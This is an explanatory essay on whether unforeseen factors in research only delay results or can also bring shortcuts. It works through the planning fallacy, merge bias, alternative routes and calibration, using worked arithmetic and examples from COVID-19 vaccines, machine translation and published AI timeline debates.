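# Unknown unknowns in research: only obstacles, or shortcuts too?

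## What it means for a surprise to be one-sided

Research forecasting means estimating when a result, such as a proof, a drug or a working machine, will first exist. For example, a team might want a program that transcribes a little-studied language with at most one wrong word in a hundred. The team forecasts five years: two to write down the rules of pronunciation, two to compile a dictionary, and one to test and correct the program.

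In the second year the team's linguists find that northern and southern speakers pronounce half of the vowels differently. They have to write a second set of rules, and the team finishes the program after seven years. Suppose instead that in the second year a different laboratory releases a speech model, trained on a hundred other languages, that learns the pronunciation of a new one from recordings alone. The team no longer needs the rules or the dictionary, and finishes by the end of that year. Nobody had either event in mind when the team made its forecast. Forecasters agree that research brings unexpected trouble like the first event, but they disagree about how often it brings unplanned help and how much room a forecast should leave for it.

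### The basic terms

An *unknown unknown* is a factor that affects the outcome but that the forecaster has not thought of. This is different from a factor the forecaster has thought of but whose size is uncertain. For example, the team may know that its progress depends on how many hours of speech volunteers will record, but not know how many hours that will be.

Whether something counts as an unknown unknown depends on who is forecasting. Browning argues in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* that many of them, perhaps most, were knowable in advance. Investigations of space shuttle disasters and budget overruns commonly find that someone on the project knew the crucial fact but that it never reached the decision-makers.

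A *hidden obstacle* is an unknown unknown that makes the result arrive later than forecast, like the second set of vowels. A *shortcut* is one that makes it arrive earlier. Shortcuts often remove the need for a step that everyone thought necessary, as the speech model did with the dictionary. That model is also a *general method*, a technique that solves many problems, including the one at hand, though nobody designed it for that one.

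The *arrival time* is the time from the forecast until the result exists. Nobody knows it beforehand, so forecasters assign a probability to each possible length. The median is the length that the arrival time is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the mean is the average of all possible lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

Two forecasts of when a result will arrive can have the same median but give very different probabilities of very late arrival. A forecast has a *thin tail* if that probability falls at least exponentially with time, and a *heavy tail* if it stays substantial. For example, two forecasts might both give a one-half chance that the result is still missing after five years. In one, the chance halves every five years, so it is 1 in 1,024 after fifty years and the tail is thin. The other has a heavy tail because the chance after *t* years is 5/(5 + *t*), which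 is still 1 in 11 after fifty years.

The two cases also differ in what a long wait implies about the time remaining. After 50 years without success, a team's median remaining wait is 5 years in the thin-tailed case, the same as on the first day, and 55 years in the heavy-tailed case.

### The planning fallacy and Hofstadter's law

The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plan will take, even when one knows that similar plans have run late. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense, and their first examples were scientists and writers. They attributed the error to an "internal approach", in which the planner thinks through the parts of the particular project. As a remedy, they suggested asking an external question: how long do such projects usually last?

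*Hofstadter's law* is the maxim that things take longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. It comes from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and was prompted by computer chess. Taken literally, it means that every forecast is too short, including revised ones. If a team moves its date from five years to seven, the law applies to the new estimate too. Kahneman and Tversky made a more moderate version of the point in the earlier report, where they noted that adding a margin for slippage is rarely enough because the corrected figure tends to stay too close to the original.

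### Step forecasts and trend forecasts

The transcription team reached its estimate of five years by imagining the steps to the goal and adding up their durations. This is a *step forecast*. The team could instead have made a *trend forecast*, which means extending a measured curve until it reaches a chosen level and taking the date at that point. Suppose the best existing program gets 8 words in a hundred wrong, down from 64 five years ago, and the error rate has halved every twenty months. Getting from 8 to 1 takes three more halvings, so the estimate is again five years.

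The two methods give the same date here, but they can fail for different reasons. A step forecast fails if the list is missing a step or includes an unnecessary one, or if the durations are wrong. A trend forecast has no list of steps, so it can't leave one out. It fails if the curve bends or if the forecaster chose the wrong level (one error in a hundred might still be too many for the program's intended users).

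Much of the written debate that Habryka hosted in *AI Timelines* (2023) depended on this difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, argued that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy and applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps. He said that nobody looks at a graph of solar power growth and then halves its slope to allow for Hofstadter's law. Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, thought Kokotajlo's timetable left very little room for the law, and expected many unforeseen things to go wrong. Asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, Kokotajlo gave a median of four years and Erdil gave forty. They also disagreed about other things, so this difference doesn't account for the whole gap.

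We can't always check either method against past projects. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of predicting when an effective cure for leukemia will be found, a nearly unique question with little or no record of similar cases. Much research is like this, which is one reason people fall back on general beliefs about whether surprises tend to be obstacles or shortcuts.

### Three claims that sound alike

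Someone who says that surprises in research only ever go one way may mean any of these:

- **Skew:** the distribution of arrival times stretches further on the late side than on the early side.
- **Optimism:** forecasters set their dates too early, so that more than half of the results arrive after the date.
- **One-sidedness:** the factors that nobody listed nearly always delay the result.

They are easy to confuse because they all predict that some projects will be very late, but a small example can distinguish them. Suppose the transcription team announces that its work will take five years, and there are five equally likely ways the work could go.

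| Arrival time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 years | A general speech model makes the rules and the dictionary unnecessary |
| 4 years | A broadcaster opens an archive of transcribed recordings that the team had never heard of |
| 5 years | Nothing unforeseen |
| 7 years | The language turns out to have two sets of vowels |
| 12 years | The recordings prove unusable, and the team has to make them again |

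The median is five years and the mean is six. The distribution is skewed because the result can come seven years late but at most three years early. Some skew is hard to avoid, since no result can arrive before the forecast is made. The forecast is not optimistic, because the team is as likely to beat its date as to miss it. The surprises are not one-sided either, because two of the four are shortcuts.

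Skew is often mistaken for optimism because the mean is longer than the median. Suppose a funder pays for many such teams. For every five of them, the funder has planned 25 years of work but should expect to pay for 30, and may conclude that researchers are too optimistic, even though each team gave an accurate median. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, suggests that this happens with software. In one set of records of estimated and actual times, the median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, while the mean ratio was 1.81. The typical task took as long as the developers had estimated, but a few tasks ran over by a large factor and raised the average. Bernhardsson cautions that this is a single dataset found online and that others may look different. If a forecaster means the date as an average, five years is one year too short in the example,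 so it matters whether a forecast is meant as a median or a mean.

If the team announces three years instead of five and the table stays the same, four of the five outcomes are late and optimism holds, even though nothing about the language, the recordings or the speech model has changed. Optimism is a fact about forecasters, so evidence for it has to compare what people predicted with what happened.

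There is good evidence of that kind for personal plans. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. Only 29.7% finished by their best estimate. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and just 48.7% met that date. In a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted when somebody else would finish a task guessed too late. This fits the idea that the optimism comes from planning one's own work, and would be hard to explain by the tasks alone.

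None of this requires an unknown unknown. Kahneman and Tversky describe a building that will be finished on time only if there are no disruptions such as late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each disruption is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people don't intuitively combine these chances correctly. With ten independent disruptions, each with a 10% probability, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A builder who listed all ten and judged each probability correctly would still be late about two times in three if they optimistically promised a date that assumed none would occur.

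Surprises can also be one-sided without a team's forecasts being optimistic. A team might be convinced, correctly, that everything it has failed to think of will slow it down, and add enough margin to its dates to cover the delays.

One-sidedness is the hardest of the three claims to check, because arrival times alone cannot settle it. If the early outcomes in the table, at two and four years, had instead happened because the linguists were fast, and the team had already listed their speed as uncertain, the five arrival times would be the same, and so would their median and mean. But every remaining unknown unknown would then be a hidden obstacle. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing what caused each departure from the forecast and what the forecaster had listed as uncertain beforehand. Project records usually contain the dates but are much less likely to contain that list.

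Ordinary usage does not help settle whether surprises are one-sided, because its wording tends to assume that they are. Browning says explicitly that uncertainties in a project can be positive or negative, and calls the positive ones opportunities. But the same essay opens by blaming unknown unknowns for many of the unwelcome surprises that derail projects, and most of its advice is about finding threats early. This emphasis makes sense for a project manager, because a missed threat can make the project fail, but it does not show how often an unlisted factor would have helped.

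There are three main views on how unknown unknowns should affect a research forecast. The first is that nearly all of them are hidden obstacles, so allowing for them can only move the date later. The second is that they also include shortcuts, so allowing for them should widen the forecast in both directions. The third is that lateness is mainly a fault of step forecasts, and that trend forecasts don't need the same correction.

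## The case that surprises only cause delay

The simplest reason to expect delay is that there is a limit to how early a project can finish and no limit to how late. Nassim Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a chapter of the book *Antifragile*, illustrates this with the flight between London and New York, which takes about seven hours. Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, has occasionally landed about twenty minutes early. He has also landed more than two hours late, and at least one of the trips took him more than two days. In the same way, a three-month project can't take less than no time at all, so he concludes that uncertainty makes nearly all projects longer. (He makes an exception for research by trial and error, which he thinks gains from surprises.)

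### How close the forecast is to the floor

The size of this effect depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose an unlisted factor is equally likely to add or remove ten years of work.

| Forecast | After a ten-year obstacle | After a ten-year shortcut | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 14 years | 0 years | 7 years |
| 40 years | 50 years | 30 years | 40 years |

The shorter forecast is only four years, so the shortcut can save no more than that, and the average moves three years later. On the longer forecast, the floor makes no difference. Even in the first row, the surprise is as likely to help as to hurt, so the floor skews the outcomes toward delay, but surprises can still save time.

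A seven-hour flight never lands six hours early, because airliners all fly at about the same speed, which puts the minimum not far below seven hours. A limit of zero wouldn't prevent that, since the flight would still take an hour. Some research has a similar minimum, such as a drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years. A proof usually doesn't, and a mathematician who expects to need ten years might find the argument next week. The minimum is therefore a much better reason to expect delay in the trial than in the proof.

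Taleb has another argument that doesn't depend on the floor. When a system is close to its capacity, bad luck adds more time than the same amount of good luck saves. He estimates that 10% more cars on the road can make a journey take 50% longer. A 30-minute drive might therefore take 45 minutes with 10% more cars, and still about 30 with 10% fewer. A driver who meets the two conditions equally often averages 37.5 minutes, even though the average number of cars hasn't changed. Something similar happens in a laboratory where one technician prepares all the samples. In a quiet week the technician has nothing to do, and in a busy week a backlog builds up. Even if quiet and busy weeks are equally common, only the busy ones affect the finishing date.

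Taleb thinks this kind of structure explains late projects better than psychology does. People in the nineteenth century had the same biases as people today, he argues, but they finished many large projects on time. The Crystal Palace, a glass exhibition hall in London more than 1,800 feet long, took nine months from organization to opening. Its builders relied on a few firms, whereas a modern project may depend on so many that one firm's failure stops the whole project.

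We can't judge from a few famous buildings how punctual nineteenth-century projects usually were. Some of the lateness must also be psychological, since the people Buehler and colleagues studied were too optimistic only about their own tasks.

### Doubt about a short forecast

In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of thirteen years until AI automated remote jobs, compared with Kokotajlo's four. She doubted the earlier date because AI systems were poor at learning new skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs, and because useful products had taken longer to appear than she had expected.

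Kokotajlo answered each of these, and Cotra agreed with much of what he said. But she argued that if the question is whether something will take four years or more than four, uncertainty on any point favors "more", with "little room for it to push in the other direction".

This differs from the time floor because the result could still arrive in two years. Suppose a forecaster's main argument implies a 50% chance of success within four years, but the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong, the only guide is that very few technologies this important arrive in any particular four-year period, so the chance is perhaps 5%. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5%, or 32%. Doubt about the argument has made the forecast later, even though the forecaster hasn't identified any obstacles.

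But the same calculation can also make an early result more likely. If the main argument implied only a 1% chance within four years, the overall chance would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%, more than double the argument's own estimate. So Cotra's remark applies to people who are confident that a result is coming soon, while those who are confident that it is a long way off should respond to doubt by moving some probability earlier.

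Cotra was less sure about longer periods. When another participant asked why the remark should hold for four years but not for twenty, she said it wouldn't be insane to believe it of twenty, but she thought there were many more examples of big, difficult changes across a whole society in twenty years than in four. In the calculation, this means replacing the 5% with a larger number, so doubt has less effect.

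### When every part has to work

Joint requirements are a stronger reason to expect delay. If a result needs several parts to work, it can't be finished before the slowest one. Suppose five groups each work on one part of a project at the same time, and each part independently has a 70% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all five are ready is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the project will probably be late even though each group can truthfully report that it will probably be on time.

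The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, calls this *merge bias*. Its *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a schedule that ends with an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. With a third test at the same odds, the chance that all three finish on time is 22%.

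Real schedules can have many more parts than this. One milestone for a US Coast Guard cutter had 57 lines of work leading directly into it. Even if each had independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance of being met on time. GAO found that a program review a few months earlier had identified just one risk.

So far the arithmetic is the same as in Kahneman and Tversky's example of the building and its possible disruptions, and a careful planner could allow for it. It becomes an argument about unknown unknowns when we consider how good and bad surprises combine. Suppose each of the five parts should take five years, but something unforeseen will happen to each, and is equally likely to make it take four years or six. The project finishes in four years only if all five surprises are good, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Otherwise it takes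 six years.

The best reason to think that surprises only cause delay is that a hidden obstacle in any part of a project can hold up the whole project, while a shortcut in one part saves time only if that part was the slowest. Even then, the next slowest part limits the saving. This argument works even if shortcuts are as common as obstacles.

The 17% depends on the parts being independent. If they tend to be late for the same reason, such as a funding cut, the chance of finishing on time is higher, reaching 70% if they are always late together. A more important assumption is that the list of parts is fixed. The speech model in the transcription example shortened the list. If a general method removes three of the five parts, the chance of finishing on time rises from 17% to 49%. If it replaces all five, the original calculation no longer applies.

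Parts can also be alternatives to each other. If researchers are trying five independent approaches to a problem and any one would be enough, they finish as soon as the first one works. Even if each approach has only a 30% chance of working on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. So before multiplying probabilities, a forecaster has to know whether the project needs all of its parts or just one.

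It can be hard to tell in advance whether surprises will only cause delay. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), disagreed about this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking a flight. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recalled that when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, everyone expected such agents within a week. Instead, about half a dozen barriers appeared, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection (an attack that uses hidden instructions to take control of the agent). He said his view would change significantly if developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application.

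Cotra suspected there were fewer separate barriers than this. An AI that could notice its own mistakes and learn from little data might solve the reliability problems all at once. If she was right, multiplying the chances of overcoming each barrier would make useful agents look further away than they were. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but we can't tell from this whether the barriers fell together or one at a time.

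### The first-step fallacy

Early success can hide how much work remains. The *first-step fallacy* is the mistake of treating a first success as evidence that the same path leads to the goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) credited the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had seen the pattern in machine translation.

In 1952 Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half of his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, many of whom felt that a working system was very close. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called this an illusion. Researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

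Suppose a team solves 80 of 100 problems in two years. At that rate, the other 20 would take six months. But if each takes ten times as long as the earlier ones did, they will take five years. Such estimates will usually be too short, because people tend to solve the easy problems first.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described the same pattern in several other parts of AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program Simon had written with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice.

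Another of Dreyfus's cases illustrates Hofstadter's law well. In 1957 a researcher promised that in about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, quoted this one and added that the best estimates he knew of gave five years for a reliable and versatile print reader. Dreyfus pointed out that those five years had also passed without one.

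Dreyfus thought AI researchers were measuring progress the wrong way. If any movement toward the goal counts, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), found that decades later people were still calling AI systems first steps, including the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She agreed with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense.

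The fallacy is a good reason not to treat early success as a sign that the goal is near, but it isn't evidence that the goal is far away. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both claimed more than the fallacy supports. Bar-Hillel believed he had an almost complete demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". Dreyfus held that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would need an entirely different sort of computer. But a digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

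Bar-Hillel was right about the hidden obstacle, but he also warned translation researchers never to let a machine choose between possible translations purely by frequency. Choosing by frequency was an early form of the shortcut that later improved translation systems greatly, which was to learn from the statistics of very large collections of text.

### A forecast with a long late tail

Ege Erdil's forecast in the 2023 dialogue allows a lot of room for hidden obstacles. His median for automating remote jobs was about 40 years, but he gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. The table compares these figures with a thin-tailed forecast, in which the chance that remote jobs are still not automated halves every 40 years, and with the heavy-tailed formula from the previous section, adjusted to a median of 40 years.

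| Still missing after | Erdil | Thin tail | Heavy tail, 40/(40 + *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75 years | 33% | 27% | 35% |
| 175 years | 20% | 5% | 19% |

Erdil's figures are close to the heavy-tailed formula. They imply that if AI still couldn't do these jobs after 75 years, there would be a 60% chance of waiting at least another century. With the thin-tailed formula, that chance would be 18%.

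The tail comes from the same kind of doubt that Cotra had about the four-year forecast. Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would later judge that a forecasting model based mainly on computing power had captured most of what mattered. He would have roughly agreed with Cotra's dates if he had been sure of that approach. If it was wrong, he saw no other clear path to the goal and expected a much longer wait. He thought it quite plausible that everyone was missing something important, though anything specific he could name was unlikely to be it.

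This argument from unknown unknowns assumes that the missing factor would cause delay. Erdil's example doesn't support that assumption very well. He had once accepted an upper limit on the computing power that AI would need, based on a comparison with evolution. He later noticed that the estimate lacked a correction, then found that the correction made almost no difference. He also openly described his numbers as betting odds that he would accept on intuition.

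Several of the surprises since then have been things that happened sooner than expected. In Erdil's median scenario, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in perhaps five years, and individual AI companies would earn around $30 billion a year in ten. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that OpenAI made $4 billion in 2024 and, on past trends, would make around $30 billion in 2026, three years after the forecast.

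In later comments on the dialogue, Erdil shortened his median from 40 years to 30. Cotra's dates moved substantially earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take people a few hours. But she had been too optimistic about agents that shop and book flights. She had expected one good enough for her to use before agents could manage hour-long programming tasks, and the programming came first. Kokotajlo, who had left the least room for delay, kept his median at 2027, so the date of the forecast that Cotra doubted has not yet arrived.

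## The case that surprises can also be shortcuts

In the comments under the dialogue Habryka hosted, Kokotajlo told a reader that unknown unknowns are different from Hofstadter's law and the planning fallacy. He wrote that research has unlisted accelerants as well as unlisted blockers, so allowing for them should add probability to dates both earlier and later than the forecaster would naively expect. He thought many people add it only to the later dates, and called this "a huge mistake".

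Suppose a forecaster thinks a result is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 20 years, then decides this range is too narrow and widens it to 2.5, 10 or 40. The median is still 10 years. The average rises from 11.7 years to 17.5, because the late outcome moves 20 years later and the early one moves only 2.5 years earlier. But the forecaster now has to prepare for a result in under three years, which the original forecast ruled out.

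The reader had worked mostly in civil engineering and consumer products, where unknown unknowns are more often obstacles than shortcuts. This didn't seem to be true of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) or the efficiency of solar panels, where surprises had been fairly balanced or even mostly helpful. The reader asked why fields differ. Kokotajlo answered that the experience with engineering projects was simply the planning fallacy, which is about how people forecast and not about the world.

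Optimism can partly explain why builders miss their dates, but building something is also different from improving a technology. A bridge needs its foundations, deck and permits before it can open, so a hidden obstacle in any of them can cause a delay. Engineers can make a solar panel more efficient through a better coating, purer silicon or narrower wiring, and if one of these disappoints, they can work on another.

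### When any route will do

In the earlier example of a project that needed five parts, each taking either four years or six, the chance of finishing in four years was only 1 in 32. If the five parts had been alternative routes to the same result, the project would have finished when the fastest one did. The chance of finishing in four years would then have been 31 in 32, with the same uncertainty about how long each part would take.

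The gain is larger when the times vary more. Suppose researchers follow five independent routes, each with a constant chance of success of about 2% a year and so an average wait of 50 years. The chance that one route has not succeeded after *t* years is e^(−*t*/50). The chance that none of the five has succeeded is the fifth power of this, e^(−*t*/10), which is the formula for a single route with an average wait of 10 years. So the first success comes after 10 years on average, compared with 50 for one route alone.

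A forecaster who knew about only one of these routes would predict an average of 50 years. An unlisted route can't delay the result unless it draws people away from a better one, and an unlisted requirement can't speed it up. An unlisted route matters most to forecasters who know of few routes. Adding one more of the same kind cuts the average time from 50 years to 25 for someone who had listed one, but only from 10 to 8.3 for someone who had listed five.

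Much of this gain disappears if the routes all depend on the same advance, such as a more sensitive instrument. In the table, each route still takes 50 years on average, but part of that time is a wait that all five share.

| Average shared wait | Average further time on each route | Average time to first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50 years | 10 years |
| 20 years | 30 years | 26 years |
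| 40 years | 10 years | 42 years |
| 50 years | 0 years | 50 years |

Routes can also share people and money. If one team divides its time equally among five routes and each goes at a fifth of the speed, each takes 250 years on average. The first success then takes 50 years on average, so the team gains nothing from having alternatives.

Researchers pursued many routes to a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2*, a review from early in the pandemic, noted that most candidates would fail but that one effective vaccine would be enough. In the past, 30% of products failed in phase I of human trials, 69% of the rest failed in phase II, 42% of those remaining failed in phase III, and regulators rejected 15% of the products that passed all three. At those rates, a candidate has about an 11% chance of approval when it enters phase I, 15% at phase II and 49% at phase III.

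By the summer of 2020, 11 COVID-19 vaccine candidates were in phase I, 8 in phase II and 3 in phase III, according to Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*. If their chances of success had been independent, the probability that all 22 would fail would have been about 1%. The real probability was higher, because many of them targeted the virus's spike protein and could have failed together if that had been a poor target.

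### When a step drops out

A step-by-step forecast will be too late if it includes an unnecessary step or puts two steps in sequence that people can do at once. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* mentions a *New York Times* estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine could be available in 2036, after academic research, trials, factory building, manufacturing, approval and distribution. But *Pandemic preparedness and response* records that the first vaccines were approved within 326 days of the sequencing of the virus's genome.

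New methods account for some of the difference. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* credits advances in genetic and messenger RNA (mRNA) technology, along with what researchers had learned from outbreaks of other coronaviruses. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein, so the manufacturer doesn't have to grow the virus or produce the protein itself. But part of the time saved came from money and from doing expensive work in parallel, which vaccine developers were already planning early in 2020. So only some of the gap between 2036 and 2020 can count as a shortcut in the strict sense of something nobody had thought of.

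A method that makes the transcription team's dictionary unnecessary saves at most the two years the team had planned for the dictionary. Shortcuts can therefore save the most time in long forecasts, and in fields where one general method replaces several steps, as happened with chess, Go and protein structure. Sometimes a team finds such a method only because it is in trouble, which is part of the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of the "Hiding Hand".

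### When the goal is open

Taleb's exception for trial and error depends on being able to discard failures. *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (Taleb, 2012) gives the example of a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it improves the dish.

Suppose a new spice is equally likely to make a dish one point better or one point worse. A cook who had to keep every change would gain nothing on average, but one who can discard the failures gains half a point per attempt, because half the attempts add one point and the rest add nothing. If the spices could move the score by three points either way, the average gain would rise to one and a half points. More generally, a change of *x* points is worth max(*x*, 0) to someone who can refuse it, and the average of max(*x*, 0) grows as *x* becomes more variable. Taleb calls this convexity.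 Uncertainty therefore helps the cook, whereas it mostly delays an airline passenger.

Taleb's medical example is the first antimicrobial drugs, which followed hundreds of trials by people such as Gerhard Domagk, who tested dyes without much understanding of the biology. Taleb recommends spreading research money over as many small trials as possible. He suggests that one trial in a thousand can produce half the total benefit, and nobody knows beforehand which one.

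This only works if failures are quick. If each trial took a laboratory a year, the one success in a thousand could be centuries away. The argument is also hard to use for predicting dates, because Taleb describes how much researchers gain, not when a particular result arrives. Someone looking for any useful drug can keep whatever turns up. A mathematician who sets out to prove one theorem and proves a different one has gained something, but may be no closer to the first. Taleb's argument therefore applies much better to a forecast of "a new class of drugs within ten years" than to a forecast of when someone will prove a given conjecture. For the conjecture, only the method is open, so an early proof would have to come from finding an alternative route or removing steps.

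### What a calibrated forecaster can expect

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Such a forecaster can't expect new information to move their average date in a known direction. If a team's average estimate is ten years from now, but the team believes that next year's news will, on average, move it to twelve, then its estimate should already be twelve.

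This rule is about the average revision, and the most likely revision can still be predictable. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99, so the expected change is zero even though a rise is almost certain.

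Arrival dates can behave the same way. Suppose a result has a 10% chance of arriving each year, so the average wait is ten years. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, the average remaining wait is still ten years, so the expected date moves one year later. If it does arrive, it is nine years earlier than expected. The average revision is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. In any given year, a forecaster will probably postpone the date even though the forecast is unbiased.

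So postponing a date several times doesn't prove that someone is too optimistic. But the rule does rule out the literal form of Hofstadter's law, because it is contradictory to give an average date that already allows for everything and also expect that date to be too early on average.

The calibration argument doesn't prove that shortcuts exist. A team might believe, correctly, that all its unknown unknowns are hidden obstacles, and add three years to its estimated completion date to cover them. Each time a stretch of work goes smoothly, the team can remove part of that margin. It can therefore revise its date earlier as well as later without ever finding a shortcut.

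The rule can't be applied to the average date when that average is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed forecasts, including the formula 5/(5 + *t*) used earlier. It still applies to the chance that the result will arrive by a given year. Carlsmith points out that you should never think it more than 50% likely that a probability you hold will later double. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2035 should think it at most 50% likely that they will ever raise that to 20%. This can be uncomfortable for people who are confident of a late date but half expect the next few years to change their minds.

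Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved both earlier and later. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his past median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. His median was perhaps 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, about 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025 and the end of 2030 in January 2026.

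A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. In 2022, his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating how fast AI would improve on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test.

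These are changes of opinion, and the oldest figures were reconstructed from answers to a somewhat different question. Kokotajlo may have moved his date partly because he learned more about the field, without anything unexpected happening in it. Still, most of the changes were toward earlier dates, which is hard to explain if unexpected developments in AI can only cause delay.

### Yudkowsky's argument that a late forecast fails either way

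Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warnings about advanced AI, made a bolder argument than Kokotajlo's. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) responded to Bio Anchors, a model by Cotra whose median forecast for AGI was about 2050. Yudkowsky argued that if AGI arrived in 2040, researchers would get there by a route the model's users didn't know about, because researchers are always looking for cheaper and faster methods. If it arrived in 2025, it might be by a known route, but then the model would also have been wrong.

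A third possibility is that the current method falls short and nobody finds a replacement in time. Suppose the current method has a 40% chance of succeeding before 2050. If it fails, and another method then has a 50% chance of succeeding by the same date, the total chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. If the replacement's chance is only 10%, the total is 46%. Erdil would probably choose a low number for the replacement, since he saw no other clear path if the approach based on computing power was wrong. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly researchers replace a method that stops working.

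Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that unknown errors should only widen a forecast. In his essay, an imaginary dialogue, one character defends an estimate that AI would need 10^43 operations, based on the computation that evolution performed. The character argues that an unknown error is equally likely in either direction, so the forecaster should widen the range without moving the median. Yudkowsky thought the estimate was predictably too high, because people would find a more efficient method than repeating evolution, even if nobody could yet say what it was. On this view, an unidentified shortcut may still be a reason to lower the median.

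The imaginary Open Philanthropy, the organization that commissioned Cotra's report, objects that the report's forecast is predictably too late only if the method it describes would work with roughly the estimated amount of computation, so that new discoveries could only improve on it. But Yudkowsky doubts that the method would work at all, and if it doesn't, the missing knowledge could cause delay. He admits that there is "some justice to that" and says that the biological estimate tells us very little about dates. Independently of that argument, he thinks its dates are too late.

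Yudkowsky had wrongly suspected that making OpenAI's GPT language models larger would stop helping much soon after GPT-3. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that the first of the two possibilities had come true, because the existing approach had paid off quickly and no new paradigm had replaced it. AGI hadn't arrived when Alexander wrote, so this judgment was based on how much earlier people had come to expect it. Alternative routes matter because Yudkowsky could misjudge one of them badly and still be right that the forecast was too late.

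### Remembered shortcuts and invented ones

People remember the shortcuts that worked and have little reason to write about a method that failed to make a dictionary unnecessary. To avoid this bias, we need forecasts that people recorded before they knew the outcome.

In June and July 2020, Kane and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada. The median best estimate was September or October 2021, and according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the survey, the average answer for the soonest possible date was June 2021. By 19 April 2021, every US state had opened vaccination to all adults.

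The experts were too pessimistic, but this doesn't mean they had overlooked a shortcut. They knew the first large trial might fail to show that its vaccine worked, and their median estimate of that chance was 40%. The trial succeeded, so an uncertainty they had already identified turned out well. Other specialists had also expected a fast result. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* surveyed more than 1,000 virus researchers in May 2020, and most thought a vaccine would likely be available within 18 months.

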